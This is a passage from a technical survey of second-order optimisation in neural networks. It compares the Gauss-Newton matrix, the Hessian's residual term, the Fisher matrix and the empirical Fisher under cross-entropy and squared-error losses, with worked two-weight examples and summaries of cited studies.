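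The training loss is misleading in the same way. The classical bound from the previous section limits $R$ by the sum of absolute errors, and both losses limit that sum. With one output, the absolute error under squared error is $\sqrt{2\ell}$. Berahas and colleagues extend the bound to many outputs, using the Euclidean norm of the errors. Under cross-entropy, the error is at most the loss itself, because $1 - p$ never exceeds $-\log p$. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) uses this to show that, along the top eigenvector of $G$, the residual term is at most a constant times the training loss. If the loss falls by a factor of 100, the limit on $R$ falls by a factor of 10 under squared error and by a factor of 100 under cross-entropy. This comparison favors cross-entropy only because it leaves out the simultaneous fall in $G$ under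 that loss.

### Two weights and one logit

The network $z = ab$ shows how the ratio behaves. Let $z$ be a single logit, let the correct label be class 1, and keep the two weights equal, so that $a = b = \sqrt z$. The Jacobian is $(\sqrt z, \sqrt z)$. Along the direction (1, 1), in which both weights grow together, $J^\top J$ has eigenvalue $2z$ and the second derivative of $ab$ has eigenvalue 1. Multiplying by the output Hessian and the output error gives

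$$G = 2z\,p(1-p), \qquad R = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{|R|}{G} = \frac{1}{2zp}.$$

The factor $1-p$, which carries both terms to zero, cancels from the ratio.

| Logit $z$ | Error $1-p$ | $G$ along (1, 1) | $H$ along (1, 1) | Ratio of $R$ to $G$ in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00091 | 0.00086 | 0.05 |

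As the logit rises from $z = 5$ to $z = 10$, the prediction error falls by a factor of almost 150, but the relative error of the Gauss-Newton approximation only halves. Below a logit of about 0.74, the left-out term is larger in magnitude than the Gauss-Newton term, so the true curvature along (1, 1) is negative while $G$ gives a positive value.

With the same weights, squared error gives a much smaller ratio. If the output is 5 and the target is 5.0067, the output error is again −0.0067, but $G$ is 10, so the ratio is about 0.0007, 150 times smaller than under cross-entropy. At an output of 10 with an error of 0.000045, the ratio is about 0.000002.

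The direction (1, −1), in which one weight grows as the other shrinks, also matters more under cross-entropy. Under both losses, $G$ is zero in this direction and the true curvature equals the size of the error, which is 0.0067 at $z = 5$. Under squared error this is negligible beside the curvature of 10 along (1, 1), but under cross-entropy it is a ninth of the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

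Counting the softmax as part of the network makes the approximation much worse. The matrix that Pooladzandi and Zhou use would give a curvature of $2z(1-p)^2$ along (1, 1), which is 0.00045 at $z = 5$, while the true curvature is more than a hundred times larger.

### The same ratio in deeper networks

The product of two weights is a homogeneous function. A network is homogeneous of degree $D$ if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its outputs by $\alpha^D$. A ReLU network with $D$ layers and no biases (the constants that many networks add in each layer) has this property.

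Differentiating $f(\alpha w) = \alpha^D f(w)$ once and twice with respect to $\alpha$, and then setting $\alpha = 1$, gives two identities:

$$J w = D f, \qquad w^\top (\nabla^2 f)\, w = D(D-1) f.$$

They determine both terms along the weight vector itself. For one example with one logit $z$ and the correct label, $w^\top G w$ is $p(1-p) D^2 z^2$ and $w^\top R w$ is $-(1-p) D(D-1) z$. The ratio of their sizes is

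$$\frac{D-1}{D} \cdot \frac{1}{zp}.$$

For $D = 2$ the ratio is $1/(2zp)$, the same as for the two-weight network. For $D = 1$ it is zero because the network is linear in its weights. As $D$ grows, it approaches $1/(zp)$, which is about 0.2 at a logit of 5.

With several examples, the ratio along $w$ is the average of the individual examples' ratios, weighted by their contributions to $w^\top G w$. If the network classifies all of them correctly, the overall ratio is at most that of the least confidently classified example. With more than two classes and equal wrong logits, the gap between the correct logit and the others takes the place of $z$.

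The scaling holds for other directions too. Multiplying the weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the Jacobian by $\alpha^{D-1}$ and the second derivatives by $\alpha^{D-2}$. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe, 2024) uses this to show that $G$ is multiplied by $\alpha^{2D-2}$ and $R$ by $\alpha^{D-2}$, apart from the change in the probabilities. The ratio of $R$ to $G$ is therefore multiplied by $\alpha^{-D}$, and the logit by $\alpha^D$. On a correctly classified example, the error $1-p$ cancels from the ratio, which falls as $1/z$ in every direction where $G$ is not zero.

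For large $z$, the error $1 - p$ is close to $e^{-z}$, so $z$ is roughly the logarithm of $1/(1-p)$, and the ratio shrinks only logarithmically as the error falls. In the two-weight network, cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% doubles the logit from 4.6 to 9.2 and cuts the ratio from 0.11 to 0.054. Under squared error, the same hundredfold reduction near a solution cuts the ratio about a hundredfold.

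*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) gives a Hessian bound with the same structure. For weights of norm $\rho$, the part of the bound from first derivatives of the logits grows as $\rho^{2D-2}$, and the part from second derivatives grows as $\rho^{D-2}$. The ratio of the second part to the first therefore shrinks as $\rho^{-D}$. Since the logarithm of one over the training loss stays between two constant multiples of $\rho^D$, the ratio also shrinks like one over that logarithm. This is consistent with the $1/z$ rule but doesn't prove it for the matrices themselves, because each part is only an upper bound.

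The rule applies when the weights grow in a fixed direction, but training also changes their direction. Networks with biases or residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are also generally not homogeneous. If the logits grew while their first and second derivatives stayed bounded, as Tang and colleagues assume for their limit, the ratio would not have to fall.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grokking or Glitching?* that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output error of the correct class to exactly zero once its logit exceeds all the others by about 16. The errors of the wrong classes are still nonzero, so the errors no longer sum to zero. In exact arithmetic, the ratio in the two-weight network would still be about 3% at that point. Few examples reach that margin in language modelling. When Liu and colleagues trained a 110-million-parameter language model, about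 4,000 of the 131,000 tokens (words or word fragments) in each step had exactly zero loss, mostly in predictable strings such as "example.org".

### Which examples dominate

Under squared error, the output Hessian gives every example the same weight in $G$, so the examples' contributions differ only through their Jacobians. Under binary cross-entropy, an example on the decision boundary has a weight of 0.25, about 5,500 times the weight of an example with a logit of 10 (0.000045). A few uncertain examples can therefore supply most of $G$ on a data set that the network otherwise fits well.

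*Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) found a sign of this in the full Hessian. Throughout training, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues aligned almost perfectly with the loss gradients of points on the decision boundary.

The same weighting applies to $R$, because the error of a correctly classified example also falls as its logit grows. So the relative error on a nearly interpolated data set depends mainly on the examples the network fits worst. If 99% of the examples have logits near 10 and the rest near 1, the ratio is much closer to the 0.68 of the uncertain examples than to the 0.05 of the confident ones.

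The weights also explain why the sharpness can drop late in training with cross-entropy. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the largest eigenvalue of the average $J^\top J$, which omits the output Hessian, kept rising until the end of training on CIFAR-10.

### How far the curvature extends

The cross-entropy output Hessian $A$ depends on the logits, so a step in weight space changes it. Moving the logit in the two-weight network from 5 to 4 raises $p(1-p)$ from 0.0066 to 0.018, nearly threefold. Under squared error, $A$ is the same everywhere, so the curvature can change only through the network's derivatives.

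Tang and colleagues measured how small the region of constant curvature can be. They trained a one-layer transformer on division modulo 53 and examined the loss along Adam's update direction just before the loss spiked. The loss was close to quadratic within about $10^{-6}$ of its minimum along that line. Beyond that, it rose roughly as the eleventh power of the distance. A typical update had a length of $6.3 \times 10^{-6}$, so a single update could leave the quadratic region.

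Their explanation keeps the exact cross-entropy but treats each gap between the correct logit and a wrong one as linear in the step, so it needs no second derivatives of the network. When the gaps are large, the loss is approximately a sum of exponentials of these linear functions. Some gaps changed so fast along the line that a tiny step multiplied their exponentials many times over. For a step of this size, a quadratic approximation using the Hessian would predict the loss badly even if $R$ were zero, and replacing $H$ with $G$ may cause less error than the quadratic approximation itself. A linearised network with the exact loss, which Roulet and Blondel distinguish from its quadratic expansion, would keep the steep rise.

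### Confident mistakes

On a confidently misclassified example, the output error is close to its maximum while the output Hessian is close to zero. Take the two-weight network at $z = 5$ again, and suppose that the label is the opposite class. The predicted probability of class 1 is still 0.9933, so $G$ is still 0.066 along (1, 1). The output error is now 0.9933 instead of −0.0067, and so is $R$ along that direction. The ratio is

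$$\frac{R}{G} = \frac{1}{2z(1-p)} \approx 15.$$

At $z = 10$ the ratio is about 1,100. It grows exponentially with confidence on a misclassified example, but falls only as $1/z$ on a correctly classified one.

The error in $G$ has a large effect on an undamped step. At $z = 5$ both weights are about 2.24, and the gradient in each is about 2.22. Dividing by the Hessian's curvature along (1, 1), which is 1.06, moves both weights to 0.14 and lowers the loss from 5.0 to 0.70. Dividing by $G$'s curvature in that direction moves both weights to about −31. Their product is about 970, which still has the wrong sign, and the loss rises to about 970. Part of this overshoot comes from linearising the network, which ignores the fact that two negative weights give a positive product. The rest comes from the near-zero curvature of cross-entropy at a logit of 5, which leads to a step of −149 in the linearised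 logit.

Squared error does not fail in this way, because its output Hessian is 1 however wrong the prediction is. A large error makes $R$ large without making $G$ small. With an output of 5 and a target of −5, the output error is 10 and $G$ is 10, so the ratio of $R$ to $G$ is 1. The approximation is poor at that point, but the ratio grows only in proportion to the error.

When the network gives a wrong answer, $A$ is small only if the network is also confident. The eigenvalues of $A$ sum to $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is close to 1 when the probability is spread over many classes. A language model that gives the actual next word a probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% over hundreds of alternatives therefore has a large output error and a large total output curvature. A model that puts 99% on a single wrong word has about the same output error for the correct class but almost no output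 curvature.

Vysogorets and colleagues produced this situation by multiplying the initial weights of two small image classifiers by a large factor. The untrained networks then made nearly one-hot predictions that were mostly wrong. The researchers measured the norms of $G$ and $R$ in a random 50-dimensional slice of weight space. As the factor grew, $G$ fell to zero and the Hessian became equal to $R$. Dividing the logits by a suitable constant, called the softmax temperature, reversed this effect. So the large weights made $G$ vanish only by making the predictions confident.

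Label noise also creates confident mistakes. Suppose that many copies of one input have a logit of 5 and that 5% of them have the wrong label. The average output error is then 0.95 × (−0.0067) + 0.05 × 0.9933, or about 0.043, and $R$ is about 0.65 times $G$ along (1, 1). If 0.67% of the labels were wrong, the share that the network predicts, the errors would average to zero and $R$ would be zero, even though each example had a nonzero error.

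### From the first step to interpolation

At the start of training, $R$ can exceed $G$ if the weights are small. This happens near the saddle of the two-weight network under either loss. Vysogorets and colleagues found the same when they shrank the initial weights, because $G$ falls faster than $R$ as the weights shrink. At the ordinary scale of initial weights, $G$ had the larger norm in both of their networks.

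The number of classes also matters at this stage. If the network gives all $K$ classes the same probability, the nonzero eigenvalues of $A$ all equal $1/K$, while the output error of the correct class is $1/K - 1$, or almost −1 when $K$ is large. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the curvature along any direction in logit space is thus at most 0.00002. Whether the large errors make $R$ large depends on how much they cancel across examples.

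| Situation | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | $A$ is 1; $R$ can exceed $G$ if the weights are small or the errors large | $A$ is about $1/K$ in each direction; $R$ can exceed $G$ if the weights are small |
| Mid-training | $G$ weights all examples equally; $R$ is proportional to the errors | Uncertain examples dominate $G$; $R$ is moderate unless errors cancel |
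| Interpolation | $G$ stays and $R$ vanishes; their ratio goes to zero with the error | Both vanish; in homogeneous networks their ratio falls as $1/z$ |
| Noisy labels, not memorised | Errors persist; $R$ is small only if they cancel | The same, with $G$ staying positive because $p$ stays away from 0 and 1 |
| Confident mistakes | $R$ grows with the error; $G$ keeps its size | $R$ is large and $G$ nearly zero; their ratio grows exponentially with $z$ |

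The entries describe the factors that the loss contributes. A network with small second derivatives has a smaller $R$ than the table suggests.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing, a common change to the targets, makes cross-entropy behave more like squared error near the end of training. It replaces the one-hot label with a target of $1 - s$ for the correct class and $s/(K-1)$ for each of the others, where $s$ is a small number such as 0.1. The best prediction is then the smoothed target, which the network can reach with finite logits.

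Liu and colleagues work out the consequence for the output Hessian. When $p$ reaches the smoothed target, the sum of the eigenvalues of $A$ is

$$2s - s^2 - \frac{s^2}{K-1}.$$

For ten classes and $s = 0.1$ this is about 0.19, whereas with one-hot labels it would go to zero. $G$ therefore does not shrink to zero as long as the weights can change the differences between logits.

With label smoothing, the residual term vanishes at the minimum because the output error, which is the prediction minus the smoothed target, goes to zero. In the two-weight network with a target probability of 0.9, the minimum is at a logit of 2.2, where $G$ equals the Hessian and its curvature along (1, 1) is 0.40. With a one-hot label, the residual term at the same weights would be about 0.25 times the size of $G$ in that direction.

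Liu and colleagues found in experiments that label smoothing removed the loss spikes caused by rounding errors, but new spikes appeared. They attribute the new spikes to sharpness that no longer falls to zero late in training.

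## The Fisher matrix, and errors that cancel on average

The classical bound on the residual term $R$ adds up absolute output errors, so it is small only if the network fits nearly every example. $R$ itself keeps the signs of the errors, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. In the label-noise example above, $R$ vanished when the share of wrong labels matched the probability the network gave them. The general condition for this cancellation follows from the Fisher matrix, which averages over labels drawn from the network's own predictions and equals the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ for both squared error and cross-entropy.

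### Labels drawn from the model

A classifier gives every possible label $y$ a probability $p(y \mid x_n)$ for the input $x_n$. To build the Fisher matrix, one draws a label from these probabilities, computes the gradient of the loss for that label, and multiplies the gradient by its own transpose. This product, the outer product of the gradient, is a matrix with one row and one column per weight. The Fisher matrix is its average over labels and inputs:

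$$F = \frac1N\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x_n)}\big[g_n(y)\,g_n(y)^\top\big], \qquad g_n(y) = -\nabla \log p(y\mid x_n).$$

The labels in the data set play no part. The gradient $g_n(y)$ is $J_n^\top \delta_n(y)$, and the Jacobian does not depend on the label, so it comes out of the expectation:

$$F = \frac1N\sum_n J_n^\top\, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_n\delta_n^\top\big]\, J_n.$$

$G$ has the same form, but with the output Hessian $A_n$ in the middle, so the two matrices are equal if the average outer product of the output error equals $A_n$.

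For cross-entropy, the output error is $\delta = p - y$, where $y$ is now the one-hot vector of a random label that is class $k$ with probability $p_k$. The average of $y$ is therefore $p$, and the average output error is zero. The average of $\delta\delta^\top$ is then the covariance matrix of $y$. Since $y$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the average of $yy^\top$ is $\mathrm{diag}(p)$. Subtracting $pp^\top$ gives the covariance $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which is the output Hessian $A$.

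For squared error, drawing a label means drawing a target from a normal distribution centred on the network's output. If the variance is one, the output error is noise with mean zero and identity covariance, and $A$ is also the identity. If the variance is $\sigma^2$, the negative log-probability is the squared error divided by $\sigma^2$, and $F$ is $G$ for plain squared error, also divided by $\sigma^2$.

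In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) credit this equality to Heskes for squared error, Pascanu and Bengio for cross-entropy, and Martens for the general case. They add that statisticians already knew it from a method called Fisher scoring.

If the labels are sampled from the model, the output error averages to zero, so each second derivative $\nabla^2 f_k$ in $R$ has an average weight of zero and $R$ averages to zero. $G$ doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the average of the Hessian over labels sampled from the model, whereas the actual Hessian uses the labels in the data set.

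The two-weight network from the previous section, with one logit $z = ab$ and equal weights, shows both averages. At a logit of 1 it predicts class 1 with probability 0.731. Along the direction (1, 1), the values are:

| Label | Probability under the model | Hessian | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.731 | 0.124 | 0.145 |
| The other class | 0.269 | 1.124 | 1.069 |
| Average over the model's labels | | 0.393 | 0.393 |

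$G$ is 0.393 along this direction whichever label is correct. That is more than three times the true value if the label is class 1 and about a third of it otherwise.

The Fisher matrix also measures how fast the predictions change as the weights move. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Martens shows that after a small step $d$, the divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities is about $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$. For squared error, this divergence is the drift loss from earlier, which compares a network with its previous outputs. Multiplying the gradient by $F^{-1}$ gives the natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in 1998. Wherever $F$ equals $G$, a natural gradient step with learning rate 1 is a Gauss-Newton step.

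### When the Fisher matrix and G differ

For any smooth model of label probabilities, the average outer product of the gradient equals the average Hessian, provided that the model supplies the labels for both averages. Differentiating $-\log p$ twice gives

$$\nabla^2(-\log p) = \frac{\nabla p\,\nabla p^\top}{p^2} - \frac{\nabla^2 p}{p}.$$

The left fraction is the outer product of the gradient with itself. To average the other fraction over labels drawn from the model, we multiply it by $p$ and sum, which leaves $\sum_y \nabla^2 p(y)$. This sum is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Applying the same identity to the outputs instead of the weights shows that $F$ contains the output Hessian averaged over the model's labels, whereas $G$ contains it at the actual label.

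The two agree if the output Hessian is the same for every label. Martens gives a condition that guarantees this: the log-probability must have the form

$$\log p(y \mid f) = f^\top T(y) - \log Z(f),$$

apart from a term that depends only on $y$. Here $T$ is any function of the label and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Distributions of this form are exponential families, and the outputs $f$ are their natural parameters. The label multiplies $f$ only linearly, so it drops out after two derivatives. For softmax cross-entropy, $T(y)$ is the one-hot label and $Z$ is the sum of the exponentiated logits.

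Martens also gives a case where the condition fails. Some regression networks predict a mean $\mu$ and the logarithm of a variance, $\gamma$, so that they can report their own uncertainty. Apart from a constant, the loss is $\tfrac12\gamma + (y-\mu)^2/(2e^\gamma)$. For a prediction of $\mu = \gamma = 0$ and a target of 2, the output Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 3.56 and −0.56. The loss is not convex in these outputs, and $J^\top A J$ can have negative eigenvalues. Averaging over targets from the predicted distribution turns the off-diagonal entries into 0 and the lower right entry into ½. $F$ is therefore still positive semidefinite, and Martens recommends using it in place of $G$. The alternative is to convert the outputs to the natural parameters $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$ before computing $G$, which produces the same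 matrix.

### Real labels and real uncertainty

Real labels come from the world, with some true probability $q_k(x)$ of label $k$ given the input $x$. Over a large set of fresh examples, the average output error for class $k$ at input $x$ is $p_k(x) - q_k(x)$, and the residual term approaches

$$R = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k \big(p_k(x) - q_k(x)\big)\,\nabla^2 f_k(x).$$

If the predicted probabilities are the true ones, this is zero, however large the error on each example.

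Suppose a certain context is followed by "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half, and a language model gives each a probability of ½. No model could have a lower average loss. The loss is 0.69 at every occurrence, and the output error is −½ for the word that appears and +½ for the other. When "tea" appears, the residual term is $-\tfrac12(\nabla^2 f_{\text{tea}} - \nabla^2 f_{\text{coffee}})$, and when "coffee" appears it has the opposite sign. Over 1,000 occurrences, the share of "tea" typically differs from one half by about 1.6 percentage points, so the average $R$ is about 3% of its size at a single occurrence. The output Hessian is the same whichever word appears, and its largest eigenvalue is ½, the maximum possible under cross-entropy. Averaging therefore nearly cancels $R$ but does not shrink $G$, even though the model has a large error at every occurrence.

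The errors can cancel even if no context repeats. If the predicted probabilities are correct in each context, the error there averages zero, and the independent contributions from different contexts tend to cancel. Along any fixed direction in weight space, what remains of $R$ shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. It can still exceed the smallest eigenvalues of $G$, which matters when inverting the matrix.

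This argument is needed for language models because their loss never reaches zero. Much of a text cannot be predicted from what precedes it, so the usual justification, that $R$ is small because the errors are small, does not apply. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) still uses it, dropping the residual term on the grounds that the prediction error per token is small near a well-trained solution. If the model gives a token a probability of ½, the error is ½ at any stage of training. Cancellation would be a better reason, but how much the errors cancel depends on how accurate the probabilities are, and only measurements such as the comparison of spectra by Meterez and colleagues can show how much of $R$ is left in a real model.

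### What breaks the cancellation

If a model's probabilities are wrong, part of the residual term remains no matter how much data one averages over. Suppose a binary classifier predicts 90% where the true frequency is 70%. The average output error is 0.2, while the output Hessian $p(1-p)$ is only 0.09. Overconfidence therefore leaves an error that does not cancel and also shrinks $G$.

A model can be calibrated in the usual sense and still have errors that do not cancel in $R$. Calibration means that, among all inputs that receive the same prediction, the labels occur as often as the model predicts. Suppose a model predicts 50% for two equally large groups of inputs, and the true frequencies are 90% in one group and 10% in the other. The model is calibrated on these inputs, but its average errors are −0.4 and +0.4, which cancel in $R$ only if the logit has the same average second derivatives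 in both groups. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) proves that the Hessian, the Fisher matrix and the average gradient outer product over real labels are equal for a calibrated model if its errors and its predicted uncertainty are also uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs.

Training enforces a weaker condition of this kind. At a minimum of the training loss the gradient, which is the average of $J_n^\top\delta_n$, is zero. The errors therefore cancel when one weights them by the first derivatives of the outputs. $R$ weights them by second derivatives, for which a zero gradient guarantees much less. One exception follows from the two identities for homogeneous networks in the previous section. For a network of degree $D$ with loss gradient $g$, they give

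$$w^\top R\, w = (D-1)\, w^\top g,$$

so $R$ has no curvature along the weight vector $w$ at any point where the gradient is zero. In other directions the errors may or may not cancel.

Memorisation breaks the cancellation in a different way. A large network can learn that "tea" followed those words in its training data and predict it there with probability 0.99. In the training set, that context always has the label the network learned, so the error always has the same sign. The error and $G$ are both small, and their ratio follows the slow $1/z$ rule. On new text, where "coffee" still appears half the time, the average error is 0.49 and the output Hessian for the difference between the two logits is 0.0099, so the weight on the second derivatives is about 50 times the weight on the first derivatives.

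*Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) reports an experiment that trained VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly with a loss of about 0.001. The Hessian still had an eigenvalue of −0.004 or below. $G$ cannot have a negative eigenvalue, so the negative curvature must come from $R$. The eigenvalue alone does not determine how large $R$ was relative to $G$.

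Even if the probabilities are perfect, the errors do not fully cancel in a small sample. If each token has two equally likely continuations, the typical remainder along a fixed direction is 18% of its single-token size for a batch of 32 tokens and 0.1% for a batch of a million. $G$ contains no labels, so it does not have this source of noise, although it still varies with the choice of inputs.

*On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the predicted probabilities are wrong, the squared difference between $F$ and $H$, summed over all matrix entries, is at most a constant times the chi-squared divergence between the true and the predicted distributions. This divergence is the squared gap between each label's true and predicted probability, divided by the predicted one and summed over labels. A label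 with a true probability of 1% and a predicted probability of one in a million contributes about 100 to the divergence, but only 0.14 to the average cross-entropy. A model with a low loss can therefore have a very large bound, although $F$ and $H$ may still be close, since it is only an upper bound.

### Moving the softmax into the network

The equality of $F$ and $G$ relies on treating the logits as the network's outputs. If the softmax counts as part of the network instead, as in the matrix that Pooladzandi and Zhou use, the loss $-\log p_c$ has first derivative $-1/p_c$ and second derivative $1/p_c^2$, which is the square of the first. Splitting the Hessian of one example at this point gives

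$$H = \frac{1}{p_c^2}\,\nabla p_c\,\nabla p_c^\top \;-\; \frac{1}{p_c}\,\nabla^2 p_c.$$

The gradient of the loss is $-\nabla p_c/p_c$, so the Gauss-Newton term is the outer product of that gradient. Averaging over the examples in the data set gives the empirical Fisher:

$$\tilde F = \frac1N\sum_n g_n g_n^\top, \qquad g_n = -\nabla\log p(y_n\mid x_n).$$

The empirical Fisher differs from the Fisher matrix $F$ only in using the recorded label $y_n$ where $F$ averages over labels drawn from the model. It is thus formally a Gauss-Newton matrix, which is one of the arguments for it that Kunstner and colleagues examine.

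They reject the argument because this split loses the property that justifies Gauss-Newton. The weight on the second derivatives is now $-1/p_c$, whose size is never below 1, so a perfect fit does not remove the residual term. Squared error with one output and error $r$ shows where the curvature goes. Its probability is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, and the same split gives

$$H = r^2 J^\top J + \big[(1-r^2)\,J^\top J + r\,\nabla^2 f\big].$$

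The bracket is the new residual term, and when the error is zero it contains the entire Hessian because the Gauss-Newton part vanishes. Splitting at the output instead leaves only $r\nabla^2 f$ in the residual term. Kunstner and colleagues propose restricting the definition of the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix to splits in which the gradient of the outer function can reach zero.

*Beyond Semantic Priors* (2026) splits the Hessian of a classification loss into gradient outer products and the average of $\nabla^2 p/p$, and describes that average as a measure of how badly the model misrepresents the data. That interpretation is correct when the average is over the true distribution, because the term then vanishes if the model's probabilities are right. But on training data that a network has fitted, the term can contain nearly all the curvature.

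The term "empirical Fisher" has two meanings. According to Kunstner and colleagues, authors close to statistics use it for $F$ itself, because $F$ averages over the inputs in a sample. Kim and colleagues use it in this sense for $G$ on the training inputs. Most machine-learning papers use it for the gradient outer products computed with recorded labels. Martens says these are often called the Fisher or even the Gauss-Newton matrix.

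### How the empirical Fisher differs from G

By the chain rule, the contribution of one example to the empirical Fisher is $J^\top\delta\delta^\top J$, and its contribution to $G$ is $J^\top A J$. With a single output, the two differ only in a number that multiplies $J^\top J$:

| Loss and prediction | Factor in $G$ | Factor in the empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, output error 2 | 1 | 4 |
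| Squared error, output error 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Cross-entropy, correct label has probability 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| Cross-entropy, correct label has probability 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy, correct label has probability 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

Under squared error, the empirical Fisher scales with the squared errors and vanishes at interpolation, while $G$ keeps its size. Under cross-entropy both vanish, but at different rates. The bound that Tang and colleagues use for the output Hessian is proportional to the probability $\varepsilon$ of the wrong classes, while the squared length of the output error is at most $2\varepsilon^2$. For the confident mistake in the last row of the table, the empirical Fisher is about 100 times too large. According to Shoham and colleagues, the ratio of the empirical Fisher's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) to the Hessian's, taken over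 a whole data set, goes to zero on overfitted training data. On new data it grows without limit if the model is wrong with ever higher confidence.

The two matrices agree for a token with two equally likely continuations, and they agree on average wherever the labels follow the model's probabilities. For example, at a predicted probability of 0.99, 99 labels in 100 each contribute 0.0001 and the remaining one contributes 0.98, for an average of 0.0099. The empirical Fisher is therefore most accurate when the data stay unpredictable and the model's probabilities reflect this, and least accurate on training data that the network has memorised.

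The empirical Fisher also has the wrong units. Doubling the loss doubles $H$ and $G$ but quadruples the empirical Fisher. *Learning Morphisms with Gauss-Newton Approximation for Growing Networks* (Lawton, Galstyan and Ver Steeg, 2024) corrects for this by dividing the outer product by twice the current loss, and calls the result a Gauss-Newton approximation. The name is accurate for one example with one output under squared error, since $r^2 J^\top J$ divided by $r^2$ is $G$. With several outputs, the corrected matrix keeps only the curvature along the direction of the output error. With cross-entropy and a single logit, dividing each example's outer product by twice its loss gives about half of $G$ if the label has a probability of 0.99, and about eleven times $G$ if it has a probability of 0.01.

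### Steps, counterexamples and noise

Martens illustrates the effect on training with one weight $\theta$ and the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$. The gradient is $\theta$, the Fisher matrix is 1, and the empirical Fisher is $\theta^2$. Dividing the gradient by the Fisher matrix gives a step of $-\theta$, which reaches the minimum in one step. Dividing by the empirical Fisher gives $-1/\theta$, so the step size is 0.1 at a distance of 10 from the minimum and 10 at a distance of 0.1. With a fixed learning rate, the method does not converge.

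Kunstner and colleagues tested the empirical Fisher on linear and logistic regression. Both models are linear in their weights, so $R$ is zero and the Fisher matrix is the exact Hessian. Any failure of the empirical Fisher is therefore due to its use of the observed labels. In a straight-line fit to 1,000 points, updates with the empirical Fisher were worse than plain gradient descent. They also ran each method for 100 steps on three public data sets, using the best learning rate and damping from a grid. The empirical Fisher did well on one classification problem. On another, its updates pointed in the right direction but had the wrong length, and on a housing regression problem, some of them pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient.

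Kunstner and colleagues point out that the empirical Fisher approaches the Fisher matrix near a minimum only if the model can reproduce the true label probabilities and has enough data, relative to its capacity, to find them. They fitted logistic regression to two clouds of points, which the model assumes have the same shape. When the shapes were the same, the empirical Fisher matched the Fisher matrix at the minimum, although the model's accuracy was only 73%. When the shapes differed, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong at the minimum, even though the accuracy was at least 85%. A good fit to the data, the condition often given in defence of the empirical Fisher, is therefore not enough. A deep network is flexible enough to meet the first requirement, but it often fails the second, since it can fit its training set almost perfectly. Its individual gradients are then close to zero, and so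 is the empirical Fisher.

More data do not make the empirical Fisher match the Hessian if the assumed noise is wrong. Thomas and colleagues show this in a simple case, estimating the mean of a set of points by minimising the squared error. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix are both the identity, but the empirical Fisher at the minimum is the covariance matrix of the points, however many there are. In linear regression with equal, independent noise in every output, the empirical Fisher is the Hessian multiplied by the noise variance.

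Many authors still choose the empirical Fisher because it needs only the gradients of the training loss. *Complete-SVD* (2026), which compresses language models, replaces the average over the model's labels with the correct label because that label matters most for the loss. The paper on recommender systems does the same because an exact Fisher matrix would need a gradient for every vocabulary token at every position. Kunstner and colleagues describe an estimate of $F$ that takes only as much computation as the empirical Fisher. It draws one label per input from the model's own predictions and computes the gradient for that label. The estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy for confident predictions because almost all of it comes from a few unlikely draws. Some programs use the most likely label instead of a random one. This fails completely under squared error, because the most likely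 target is the network's own output and the gradient is always zero.

Optimizers based on squared gradients, such as Adam, work well despite this. Kunstner and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues both suggest that the gain comes from adapting to noise in the gradients, and Dangel and colleagues repeat the suggestion in their tutorial. The empirical Fisher is the second moment of the single-example gradients, so dividing by it shortens steps in directions where examples disagree. *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) warns that the empirical Fisher can distort the local curvature if the model is wrong or far from convergence.

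The speed of a second-order method can depend on how the gradient noise relates to the curvature. Thomas and colleagues simulated this on a 20-dimensional bowl whose curvatures ranged from 1 to 400, adding the same total noise to the gradients in each run. Newton's method took 29 steps to come within 0.01 of the minimum loss when the noise was proportional to the curvature, and 2,663 steps when it was inversely proportional. Gradient descent took between about 1,700 and 2,100 steps in all cases.

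### How close the three matrices are in trained networks

Thomas and colleagues also measured $H$, $F$ and the empirical Fisher in trained classifiers. They shrank the images in three standard data sets to 7 by 7 grey pixels, which kept the models small enough to compute all three matrices exactly. They trained a logistic regression model, two fully connected networks and two small convolutional networks for 750,000 steps, with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of data, and compared the matrices every 75,000 steps.

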